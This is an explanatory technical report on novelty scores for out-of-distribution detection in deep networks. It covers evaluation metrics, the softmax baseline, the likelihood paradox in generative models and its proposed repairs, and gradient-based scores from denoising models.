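# Novelty scores for out-of-distribution detection in deep networks

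## What a novelty score is and how it is judged

A deep neural network is a function with many layers of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure fits to a collection of examples. After training, the network returns an answer for any input of the right format, even one that resembles nothing in the collection. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising these unfamiliar inputs. It matters most where a wrong answer can injure someone. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a traffic-sign detector developed for the European market that is given a Chinese sign. A classifier whose classes are all European signs can only label it as one of those.

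A novelty score is a number s(x) that a detector computes to judge whether an input x of unknown origin comes from the same distribution as the training data. A distribution is a source that yields some inputs often, others rarely and others never. The detector compares s(x) with a threshold λ. If s(x) is below λ, the detector accepts x as in-distribution (ID). Otherwise it flags x as out-of-distribution (OOD). The score need not be a probability or have an upper limit.

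Papers differ on whether a higher score means that an input is more novel or less novel. Higher means more novel in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), while *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) accepts an input as in-distribution when its score is high. In this report, higher always means more novel, and scores that run the other way are multiplied by −1. Papers on generative models also use "score" for an unrelated quantity, the vector that gives the direction and rate of fastest increase of the log probability density at each point of input space. This report calls that vector the log-density gradient to distinguish it from a novelty score, which is a single number.

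The term "out-of-distribution" describes where an input came from, but a detector has only the input, and a different source can produce an input identical to a training example. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed a strict one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors. It requires that, for any share below 100%, some region of input space contain more than that share of the OOD distribution's probability and practically none of the ID distribution's. A source that produces training-like inputs half of the time does not meet this definition. This report uses a looser definition that counts any distribution other than the ID distribution as OOD, so the two can overlap, and where they do, no score can tell their inputs apart.

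### Which differences count

In a semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes that are missing from the training data, as when a network trained on cats and dogs receives an image of an aeroplane. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The distribution p(x) of inputs changes, but the probability p(y|x) of a label y given an input x does not.

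Most work in the field tries to detect only semantic shift, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). The reason is that a good classifier should recognise a blurred dog as a dog, so a detector that rejects the picture discards a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore count blurred dogs as ID. When they added such images to the ID test data, all the approaches they tried had serious trouble. But Yang and colleagues also point to medical image classification, where it may be safer to reject any input that differs from the training data, and Valdenegro-Toro counts even a dog whose breed is missing from the training data as OOD. Under the definition used here, covariate shift does produce OOD inputs, so a benchmark that labels them ID tests a narrower skill.

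Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs do not. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets by content. They class other photographs of objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes make resemblance hard to judge, so they sort its test sets by how well existing detectors perform on them. Near-OOD on ImageNet therefore means roughly "hard for existing detectors". *COOkeD* (2025) instead defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift, and far-OOD data as also having a marked covariate shift. Because the definitions differ, so do the labels. For example, Zhang and colleagues class the iNaturalist photographs as far-OOD, while Valdenegro-Toro lists them as near-OOD.

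Outlier detection is a different problem from OOD detection. An outlier detector receives a whole dataset, including any contamination, and picks out the members that differ from the majority. Yang and colleagues mention dataset cleaning as a typical use. An OOD detector learns from one dataset and then evaluates new inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that an outlier may be a rare sample from the training distribution itself, in which case the distribution has not shifted.

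### What a detector may learn from

Some detectors learn what normal inputs look like from unlabelled ID data alone. Others also use class labels to train a classifier, then compute the score from its outputs or inner layers. A post-hoc detector computes the score from an already trained network without changing it. Krumpl and colleagues note that this avoids resource-intensive retraining, preserves accuracy on ID inputs, and requires no OOD examples, which are unavailable before deployment.

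A third group does train on examples of outliers. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) names Outlier Exposure, which adds an auxiliary set of outliers to training, as the representative of this approach. Yang and colleagues report that such training can give much better results, but that the gain depends heavily on how the training outliers relate to those encountered later. Valdenegro-Toro argues that the simplest version, a classifier with the two classes "ID" and "OOD", will probably do well on the kind of outlier it trained on and fail on others, because the possible OOD inputs are unlimited. Some methods generate outliers when none are available.

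Access to outliers also makes it easy to accidentally invalidate the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues require that OOD training images and OOD test images share no categories. The categories overlapped in the previous version of their benchmark, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made this point in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead. The curve plots the share of one class that the detector gets right against the share of the other that it gets wrong, at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a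 higher novelty score than a random ID input, with ties counting half.

Suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four OOD inputs score 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 6. The OOD input at 2.5 outscores two ID inputs, the one at 3.5 outscores three, and those at 5 and 6 outscore all four. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID input, so AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

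FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is measured at a single threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) defines a version in which the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. A lower FPR95 is better. With four ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold sits just above 4. The OOD inputs at 2.5 and 3.5 fall below it, so FPR95 is 0.5.

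Some papers reverse the definition by setting the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and counting the ID inputs wrongly flagged. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found authors citing one another across the two conventions without saying which they meant. In the example, both versions happen to give 0.5. If the lowest OOD score were 0.5 instead of 2.5, the first version would still give 0.5, but the reversed one would give 1. AUROC is the same under both conventions because swapping the classes and the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

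Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it does not change with the proportion of OOD inputs, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes. This is a limitation because that proportion affects what share of the alarms a user sees are false. Suppose a detector rejects 5% of ID inputs and catches half of the OOD ones, and 1 input in 100 is OOD. Out of 10,000 inputs, it raises 50 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

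AUROC also doesn't measure how wide the gap between the groups is. If the highest ID score is 4, AUROC is perfect whether the OOD scores are all 4.01 or all 400. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object to this in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, because a deployed detector needs a threshold and a narrow gap leaves little room for choosing one. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) adds that AUROC doesn't measure how well the classifier performs on accepted inputs.

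### Features, logits and the softmax baseline

A classifier processes an input in stages. Its inner layers turn the input into a list of activations, the features; most methods take them from the last layer before the output. The output layer turns the features into one raw number per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

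p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 give a largest probability of only 0.51. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. This loss falls as the network puts more probability on the correct class, and it has no term for inputs that belong to none of the classes.

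Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, to detect OOD inputs. With the sign flipped, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) writes it, the novelty score is

s(x) = −max_k p_k.

The two inputs above score −0.94 and −0.51, so the second counts as more novel. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the score.

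The 2016 experiments showed that this number can be misleading on its own but still useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST gave random Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%, which looks like confident recognition. Yet real digits tended to get even higher values, and the score separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes was 0.95. The baseline did worst on text close to the training data. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire, it separated newswire from weblogs with an AUROC of only 0.61.

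*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate detectors for deep networks. Ten years after that paper, *SABRE* (2026) still describes the softmax score as the most cited post-hoc score. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks of identical architecture and found that none was best in every case. On the near-OOD images of *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the lowest FPR95 among 21 post-hoc detectors was 64.4%.

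### The manifold hypothesis and a circle

Softmax probability compares the known classes, while other scores try to measure how far an input lies from the data. These scores assume that the data occupy a definite region. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface of far lower dimension than the space containing it. For example, a grey image of 64 × 64 pixels is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, one for each pixel, and nearly all points in that space look like static. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) define the intrinsic dimension as the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface around any of its points. They cite a set of 64 × 64 face images whose intrinsic dimension is believed to be 3, and estimates of about 8 to 11 for images of the handwritten digit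 1.

Common estimators of intrinsic dimension compare the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours. This works because doubling the radius around the point doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. Using two such estimators, *3L-D* (2026) found that its clean photographs lie on a low-dimensional manifold. But in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) say it is debated whether data lie on such a manifold. They show that the same two estimators underestimate the dimension, by a margin that grows drastically with the true dimension, which makes a low estimate weaker evidence for a low-dimensional manifold than it seems.

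The data may also lie on several disconnected manifolds, perhaps one per class. Schulte and Rügamer cite earlier work that suggests this for common image sets. *3L-D* found no sign of separate manifolds, but it compared levels of illumination, not classes. Separate manifolds would matter for a detector because inputs that fall between them would be OOD despite being surrounded by normal data.

A circle gives a simple example of the same difficulty. Suppose the training data are spread evenly over the unit circle in the plane. Dividing a pair of independent standard normal numbers by the pair's length produces such a point. The data manifold is one-dimensional, and the ambient space is two-dimensional. Later sections use three test points: A = (1, 0) on the circle, B = (0, 0) at its centre, and C = (1.3, 0) outside it. The true distance from a point x to the data is | ‖x‖ − 1 |, where ‖x‖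 is the length of x, so A, B and C lie at distances 0, 1 and 0.3.

B is the farthest of the three points from the training data, even though it is the average of that data. A detector that scored inputs by their distance from the average would give every point on the circle a 1, B a 0 and C a 1.3. It would rank C above the circle and B below it, so its AUROC would be 0.5 with B and C as the OOD inputs. The true distance ranks both above the circle, for an AUROC of 1. B is also a problem for projection, which maps an input to a nearby point on the manifold and leaves points already there unchanged. C projects to (1, 0), but every point on the circle is equally close to B.

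### Three smallest perturbations

Many detectors rely on a smallest perturbation, meaning the smallest change to an input, under a stated measure of size, that achieves a stated result. Papers use similar words for three quantities that differ in the result required. The table gives their values on the circle, with size measured as straight-line length. The class-boundary value is for a classifier that separates the left half of the plane from the right.

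| Smallest perturbation | What the change achieves | What signals novelty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the data | Puts the input on the data manifold | A large value | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Out of the data | Makes a normal point abnormal | Mainly a way to train a boundary | 0.1 | – | – |
| Across a class boundary | Changes the classifier's answer | A small value | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |

The length of the change that brings an input back to the data equals the true distance, so it can serve directly as a novelty score. Even here, the score depends on how the size of the change is measured. If only the largest change to any single coordinate counts, B is about 0.71 from the circle instead of 1, because a diagonal step changes both coordinates at once.

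The change that takes normal data out starts from a point known to be normal. On a perfectly thin circle, any outward step leaves the data, so we need a tolerance. If everything within 0.1 of the circle counts as normal, A has to move just over 0.1 to leave, and B and C are already outside. This change is mainly used in training, where points just outside the normal region can serve as artificial outliers for learning the detector's boundary.

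The change that crosses a class boundary is defined by the classifier's answer, without direct reference to where the data lie. The hope is that a network's answer is easier to change when the input is unfamiliar. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) gives some support for this. It describes a detector, PRO, that perturbs its inputs and uses the fact that confidence falls more for OOD inputs than for ID ones. In the circle example, the idea works for B, which is on the boundary between left and right, so the slightest change to the input changes the answer. It fails for C, which is farther from that boundary than any training point and so scores as more normal than the training data.

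## Scoring by likelihood

Unlike a classifier, a generative model estimates the training distribution itself, and a detector can then flag the inputs to which the model gives a low probability. For continuous inputs such as images, any single point has probability zero, so these models work with a density, which is probability per unit of volume. The density p(x) that a trained model gives an input is the input's likelihood, and the novelty score is its negative logarithm:

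s(x) = −log p(x).

### How a model assigns a density

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an input x into a latent point z = f(x) with the same number of coordinates. The designer picks a simple density p_Z for z, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of x:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x. For example, in one dimension, f(x) = x/2 halves every length, so p(x) = ½ p_Z(x/2), a Gaussian twice as wide and half as tall as the standard one.

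Computing the determinant of a general 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for every image would make training very slow. Flows avoid this with coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of the coordinates unchanged and rescales and shifts the other half by amounts that a network computes from the unchanged half. The log-determinant is then the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors. Glow, the flow used in many of the experiments below, stacks such layers.

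Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the N training examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ).

With enough data, this loss approaches the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model. The entropy does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. No term in the loss concerns inputs away from the data. Their density is constrained only indirectly, because the total probability must be 1 and assigning more of it to one region leaves less for the others.

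A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a decoder network that gives a distribution p(x|z) over inputs for each latent point z. Its density is the average of p(x|z) over all z, an integral too large to compute. A second network, the encoder, proposes latent points q(z|x) that could have produced x, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

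The score is then the negative of an estimate of log p(x), and this bound is often used as the estimate. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN, a third type of model, compute p(x) by multiplying together the probability of each pixel value given the ones before it.

Likelihood puts all three points of the circle example in the right order, including the centre, which distance from the average misranks. A perfectly thin circle has no density in the plane, so we blur it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. The exact score, which is the negative log-density, is then 1.1 at A on the circle, 2.4 at C outside it and 11.1 at B in the centre.

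### The likelihood paradox

Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting low-density inputs in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on modern generative models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it can fail badly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. They measured −log₂ p(x) per pixel value, in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images averaged 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so Glow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood by about 3,300 bits per image.

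The same thing happened with a flow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Clothes averaged 2.958 bits and handwritten digits 1.833. PixelCNNs and VAEs also failed on both pairs. However, a flow trained on house numbers does give CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods, so reversing the sign of the score would fix the reverse case but break this one.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes of the gap. It was there throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped, and averaging five separately trained flows left it nearly unchanged. The determinant term seemed a likely cause because it accounted for the high likelihood of the house numbers, but a flow whose determinant is the same for every input still assigned them the higher likelihood.

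For that constant-volume flow, they derived an approximate explanation. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. Summed over pixels, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Near the common average, the Gaussian's log-density curves downwards, so data that stay closer to the average score higher, whatever weights the flow has learned. As this predicts, fading images towards grey raised their likelihood. However, the derivation is a second-order expansion around a single point and covers only constant-volume flows.

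### Typical sets

In high dimensions, samples may almost never fall near the densest point of a distribution. For example, the log-density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest at the origin. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 3,072 squared normal numbers that average 1 each, so samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the origin, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The log-density is about 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher at the origin than at a typical sample, but samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has far less volume than the shell at radius 55.

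Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers are in the position of the origin. This would explain why the CIFAR-10 flow never generates anything like them. Their repair is to check whether an input belongs to the typical set, the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the average, H:

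s(x) = | −log p(x) − H |.

The test estimates the entropy H from the training data. In the Gaussian example, the origin scores 1,536, while a typical sample scores at most a few dozen. For a batch of inputs, the test averages −log p(x) over the batch before comparing it with H. It sets the threshold using repeated draws from held-out in-distribution data.

With about 1% false alarms on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten. But batches help only when all their inputs come from one source, which is often not guaranteed in deployment. The test also relies on novel inputs having unusually high or low likelihoods, which they don't always have. For a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value. A PixelCNN trained on clothes gave the letters in NotMNIST likelihoods similar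 to those of clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images per batch.

Researchers disagree about whether typicality is the cause. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the failures to errors in the learned density instead. If images of house numbers could not occur in CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) based another test on the difference between the typical set and the region of highest density. They took the test's success as a sign that the models are not necessarily badly calibrated.

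*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence against estimation error as the full explanation. A flow trained on images of clothes assigned lower likelihoods to its own generated samples than to handwritten digits. Those samples come from the model's own distribution, so a poor fit to the training data can't explain why they scored lower than the digits. It could still explain why the model assigns such high density to the digits.

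### Complexity and background

For inputs from any source q, the average negative log-likelihood under a model p splits exactly into two parts:

E_q[−log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p).

The first part is the entropy of the source, the number of bits its inputs need even under a perfect description. The second is the number of extra bits needed to describe them with the wrong model. *Resultant* (2024) cites this split as a representative analysis of the paradox, but still calls the paradox unresolved.

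The 2018 figures illustrate the split. A flow trained on SVHN used 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, so the entropy of those images is at most 2.057. The CIFAR-10 flow used 2.389 on the same images, so at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image, must be mismatch. The CIFAR-10 flow therefore describes house numbers badly, but it still gives them a high likelihood because the images are so simple.

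In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested this by averaging random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a flow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step. Across a dozen datasets, the likelihoods from CIFAR-10 models had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the losslessly compressed image. An ordinary image compressor would have performed about the same as the generative model at detecting novelty.

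Their repair subtracts the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

s(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where d is the number of values in the image. A compressor that needs few bits for an image in effect gives it a high probability, so the score is a likelihood ratio between a general-purpose model and the trained one. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. The gain was smaller on the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100, from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with the autoregressive PixelCNN++.

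Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learn the general-purpose model instead. They suppose that an input consists of a background part and a meaningful part, generated independently. A second model with the same architecture trains on damaged copies of the data, in which random changes to (typically) 10–20% of the values destroy the meaning but leave the background statistics. The score is

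s(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x).

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. For clothes against digits, the share of black pixels correlated with the likelihood at 0.85. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for that pair and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

They also tried a more practical problem, detecting DNA from bacteria discovered after the training data's cutoff date. Likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases, and the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to only 0.755. The amount of damage needs tuning, and they tuned it on other OOD data, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN test.

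These ratios do less well outside the cases that inspired them. Kamkari and colleagues applied the background ratio to flows and got only 0.299 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, both repairs did worse than plain likelihood, which reached 0.987, compared with 0.771 for the complexity correction and 0.302 for the background ratio. The complexity correction does worse because CIFAR-10 images are complex. Their high negative log-likelihood under the SVHN flow correctly marks them as novel, but they also have a large compressed size, and subtracting that size removes part of the signal.

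Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the part of the models' likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels, and proposed a ratio that corrects for it. When Kamkari and colleagues adapted this ratio to their own diffusion model, it scored 0.829 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.326 with the roles swapped.

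### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model may not detect anomalies, because density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. Suppose an invertible map shrinks the area around C to a tenth of its size and leaves the area around A unchanged. The density at C becomes ten times higher, and its log-density relative to A rises from −1.3 to +1.0, so C now ranks as more normal than A, although the data are the same and no information is lost.

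Le Lan and Dinh prove two general versions of this. First, by reshaping a single coordinate, one can give every point almost any density, provided the chosen densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. Second, in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that a flow's latent points follow a Gaussian is therefore not enough to tell which inputs are unusual. Typicality tests also depend on the density, so they fail in the same way.

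In one example, which uses ordinary pixel values, an image is almost entirely near-black, with rare white pixels that most people would call anomalies. The white pixels all fall in a tiny range of colours, so their density is as high as that of the near-black pixels. With a perfect model, scoring by density flags a particular dark grey instead of white.

The result rules out a guarantee that likelihood will detect outliers, but we can't use it to predict which datasets will cause trouble, because in practice everyone uses the same pixel coordinates and nobody picks them to fool a detector. Image complexity better explains the direction of the SVHN failure.

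The proofs do clarify why ratios are attractive. A change of coordinates multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone must choose the background density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that without some such assumption, no method can guarantee a result better than chance. In a 2025 critique discussed further in the section on benchmarks, Li and colleagues make the related point that p(x) alone does not determine the probability that x is OOD.

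### Low intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues explain the paradox through the dimension of the data. Their example is a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one holds nearly all the probability and is spread out in two directions, like a thin sheet. The other has a tiny weight δ and is spread out in one direction, like a thread. Both have width σ in the wide directions and ε in the narrow ones. The thread's peak density is about δσ/ε times the sheet's. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the thread is ten times denser at its peak, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Making the thread thinner would raise its density further without changing its probability.

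Simple images may lie on such threads. This would explain why house numbers get a high likelihood yet don't appear among the samples. It would also explain why the effect is one-way, because a high density over a higher-dimensional region would carry a lot of probability, and the model would then generate images from that region. It doesn't explain why a flow should put density on house numbers, for which Kamkari and colleagues cite an earlier paper. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) showed that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share, more than they learn the content of the images. Changing the coupling layers reduced the problem. Another option is to fit the density to a classifier's features, a method covered under feature distances.

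The repair adds a second measurement, the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of the model's distribution around x. For a flow, one can take the derivatives of the map from latent space to images and count the directions in which a small latent step moves the image by more than a cutoff. One sets the cutoff on the training data using local principal component analysis, a simpler estimator that needs neighbouring data points. For a diffusion model, the log-density gradients at slightly noisy copies of x point back towards the manifold, so the LID is d minus the number of independent directions among them.

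The detector accepts an input only if its log-likelihood and its LID both exceed their thresholds. This rule assumes that ID and OOD data lie on separate manifolds and that any novel input with a high likelihood has a lower dimension than the training data. The diffusion estimator gives very different LID values from older estimators, but detection only requires that the estimates rank inputs correctly.

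With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the double threshold raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.936, and against CelebA from 0.391 to 0.655. With a flow trained on SVHN, it matched the 0.987 of plain likelihood, but it could not have scored lower. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the reported area uses the best pair at each rate. Those pairs always include one with the LID threshold set so low that it has no effect, which is the same as using plain likelihood. A user with no OOD examples could not know which pair was best.

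### Goodness-of-fit tests in noise space

A newer approach tests the latent vector directly instead of using its likelihood. A typicality test on log-density can accept a vector that is clearly not random noise, such as z = (1, 1, …, 1) in 3,072 dimensions, whose length of √3,072 gives it exactly the average log-density under a standard Gaussian. If z came from that Gaussian, its coordinates would look like 3,072 independent draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution, so a single image provides a large enough sample for a statistical test.

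Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, turn this into a detector called SITN. They use a continuous normalizing flow, in which a network outputs the velocity that moves a point gradually from noise to data. To train it, they draw a noise vector z, an image x and a time t between 0 and 1, and fit the network's output at the point (1 − t)z + tx to the difference x − z. To score an image, they run the flow backwards from the image to noise and apply two tests to that noise.

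The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, measures how far the sorted coordinates depart from a normal distribution. The second tests for correlation between coordinates. It is the standard deviation of the power spectrum (the strength of each frequency in z) divided by its mean, and it is about 1 for pure noise and higher for regular patterns. The two tests detect different faults, so a noise vector sorted from smallest to largest passes the first but fails the second. SITN converts each statistic to its rank among held-out ID images and uses the larger rank as the novelty score.

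The table gives AUROCs from Bomatter and colleagues, who used the same kind of flow for every method.

| Training data | Novel data | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
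| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The first column shows that the paradox still occurs in a modern flow eight years after its discovery. SITN is the only method in the table that scores above 0.9 on five of the six pairs. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood and 0.69 for typicality. The next-best method, DoSE, averaged 0.78. It checks how common an input's likelihood and its two components are among training images. SITN's worst result was 0.60, on images with altered contrast.

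The weak CelebA result in the second row partly reflects a stricter test. CelebA photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so one set needs resizing. Bomatter and colleagues shrink the CelebA photographs. They cite an earlier detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA photographs. The detector had probably picked up the blur in the enlarged images. None of the six pairs is as close as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the table doesn't measure near-OOD performance.

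SITN needs no OOD data, and its threshold comes with a bound on false alarms. If the user asks for a rate α and has n calibration images, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

For α = 5%, δ = 5% and 5,000 images, this comes to about 20%, so the guarantee is loose at the scale of their experiments. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 were much closer to the requested ones.

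The method's main known fault is that the flow does not turn large patches of flat colour into proper noise. The patches remain visible in z, and the normality test flags them even in ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network architecture is the cause. The method also has no theoretical guarantee of detecting novel images. Le Lan and Dinh's second result implies that many maps turn the same training data into a perfect Gaussian, and that some of them send a given novel image to noise that looks ordinary. The test therefore relies on flow matching with this kind of network finding a map that leaves visible traces of novelty, and so far the evidence that it does comes from experiments on three image datasets.

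## Scoring by the slope and curvature of the log-density

A likelihood score uses the height of the log-density at an input, while other detectors use its slope and curvature. Multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change the gradient of its logarithm, so a network can learn the slope and curvature without having to make the density integrate to 1 over all of input space. Diffusion models learn this gradient to generate images, so a detector can often reuse an existing diffusion model.

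### Learning the gradient by removing noise

The true density is unknown, so there are no true gradients to train on. Denoising score matching gets around this by training a network to remove noise. It takes a clean training example u, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to get x = u + σε, and trains a denoiser D to recover u:

L = E ‖u − D(x, σ)‖².

Many clean examples could have produced the same x. The output with the lowest expected loss is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given x. Tweedie's formula, given in this form by Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, connects that average to the log-density gradient:

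E[u | x] = x + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x).

The density of the noisy data, p_σ, is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible u. The gradient of each bump at x is its height there times (u − x)/σ². Dividing the average of these gradients by p_σ(x) gives the gradient of log p_σ, which is therefore the average of (u − x)/σ² weighted by bump height. This is the formula rearranged. With a trained denoiser, the gradient of log p_σ is the output minus the input, divided by σ². Many diffusion models predict the noise ε instead of the clean image, and in that case the gradient is the predicted noise divided by −σ.

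### Why the gradient points at the data

The gradient thus points along a weighted average of the vectors from x to the data points. The weights fall off quickly with distance, so the nearest data dominate when σ is small. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) proves that as σ shrinks to zero, the direction of the gradient at x approaches the direction from x to its projection onto the data manifold.

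The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth, bounded manifold without edges, and that their density along it is smooth and stays above some positive minimum. The point x must also be close enough to the manifold to have a unique nearest point on it. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) defines the reach as the largest distance within which this always holds. The reach of the unit circle is 1.

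At small noise, then, the denoised point is close to the projection, and the step from x to the denoised point is close to the smallest perturbation back to the data. Its length can serve as a novelty score:

s(x) = σ² ‖∇ log p_σ(x)‖.

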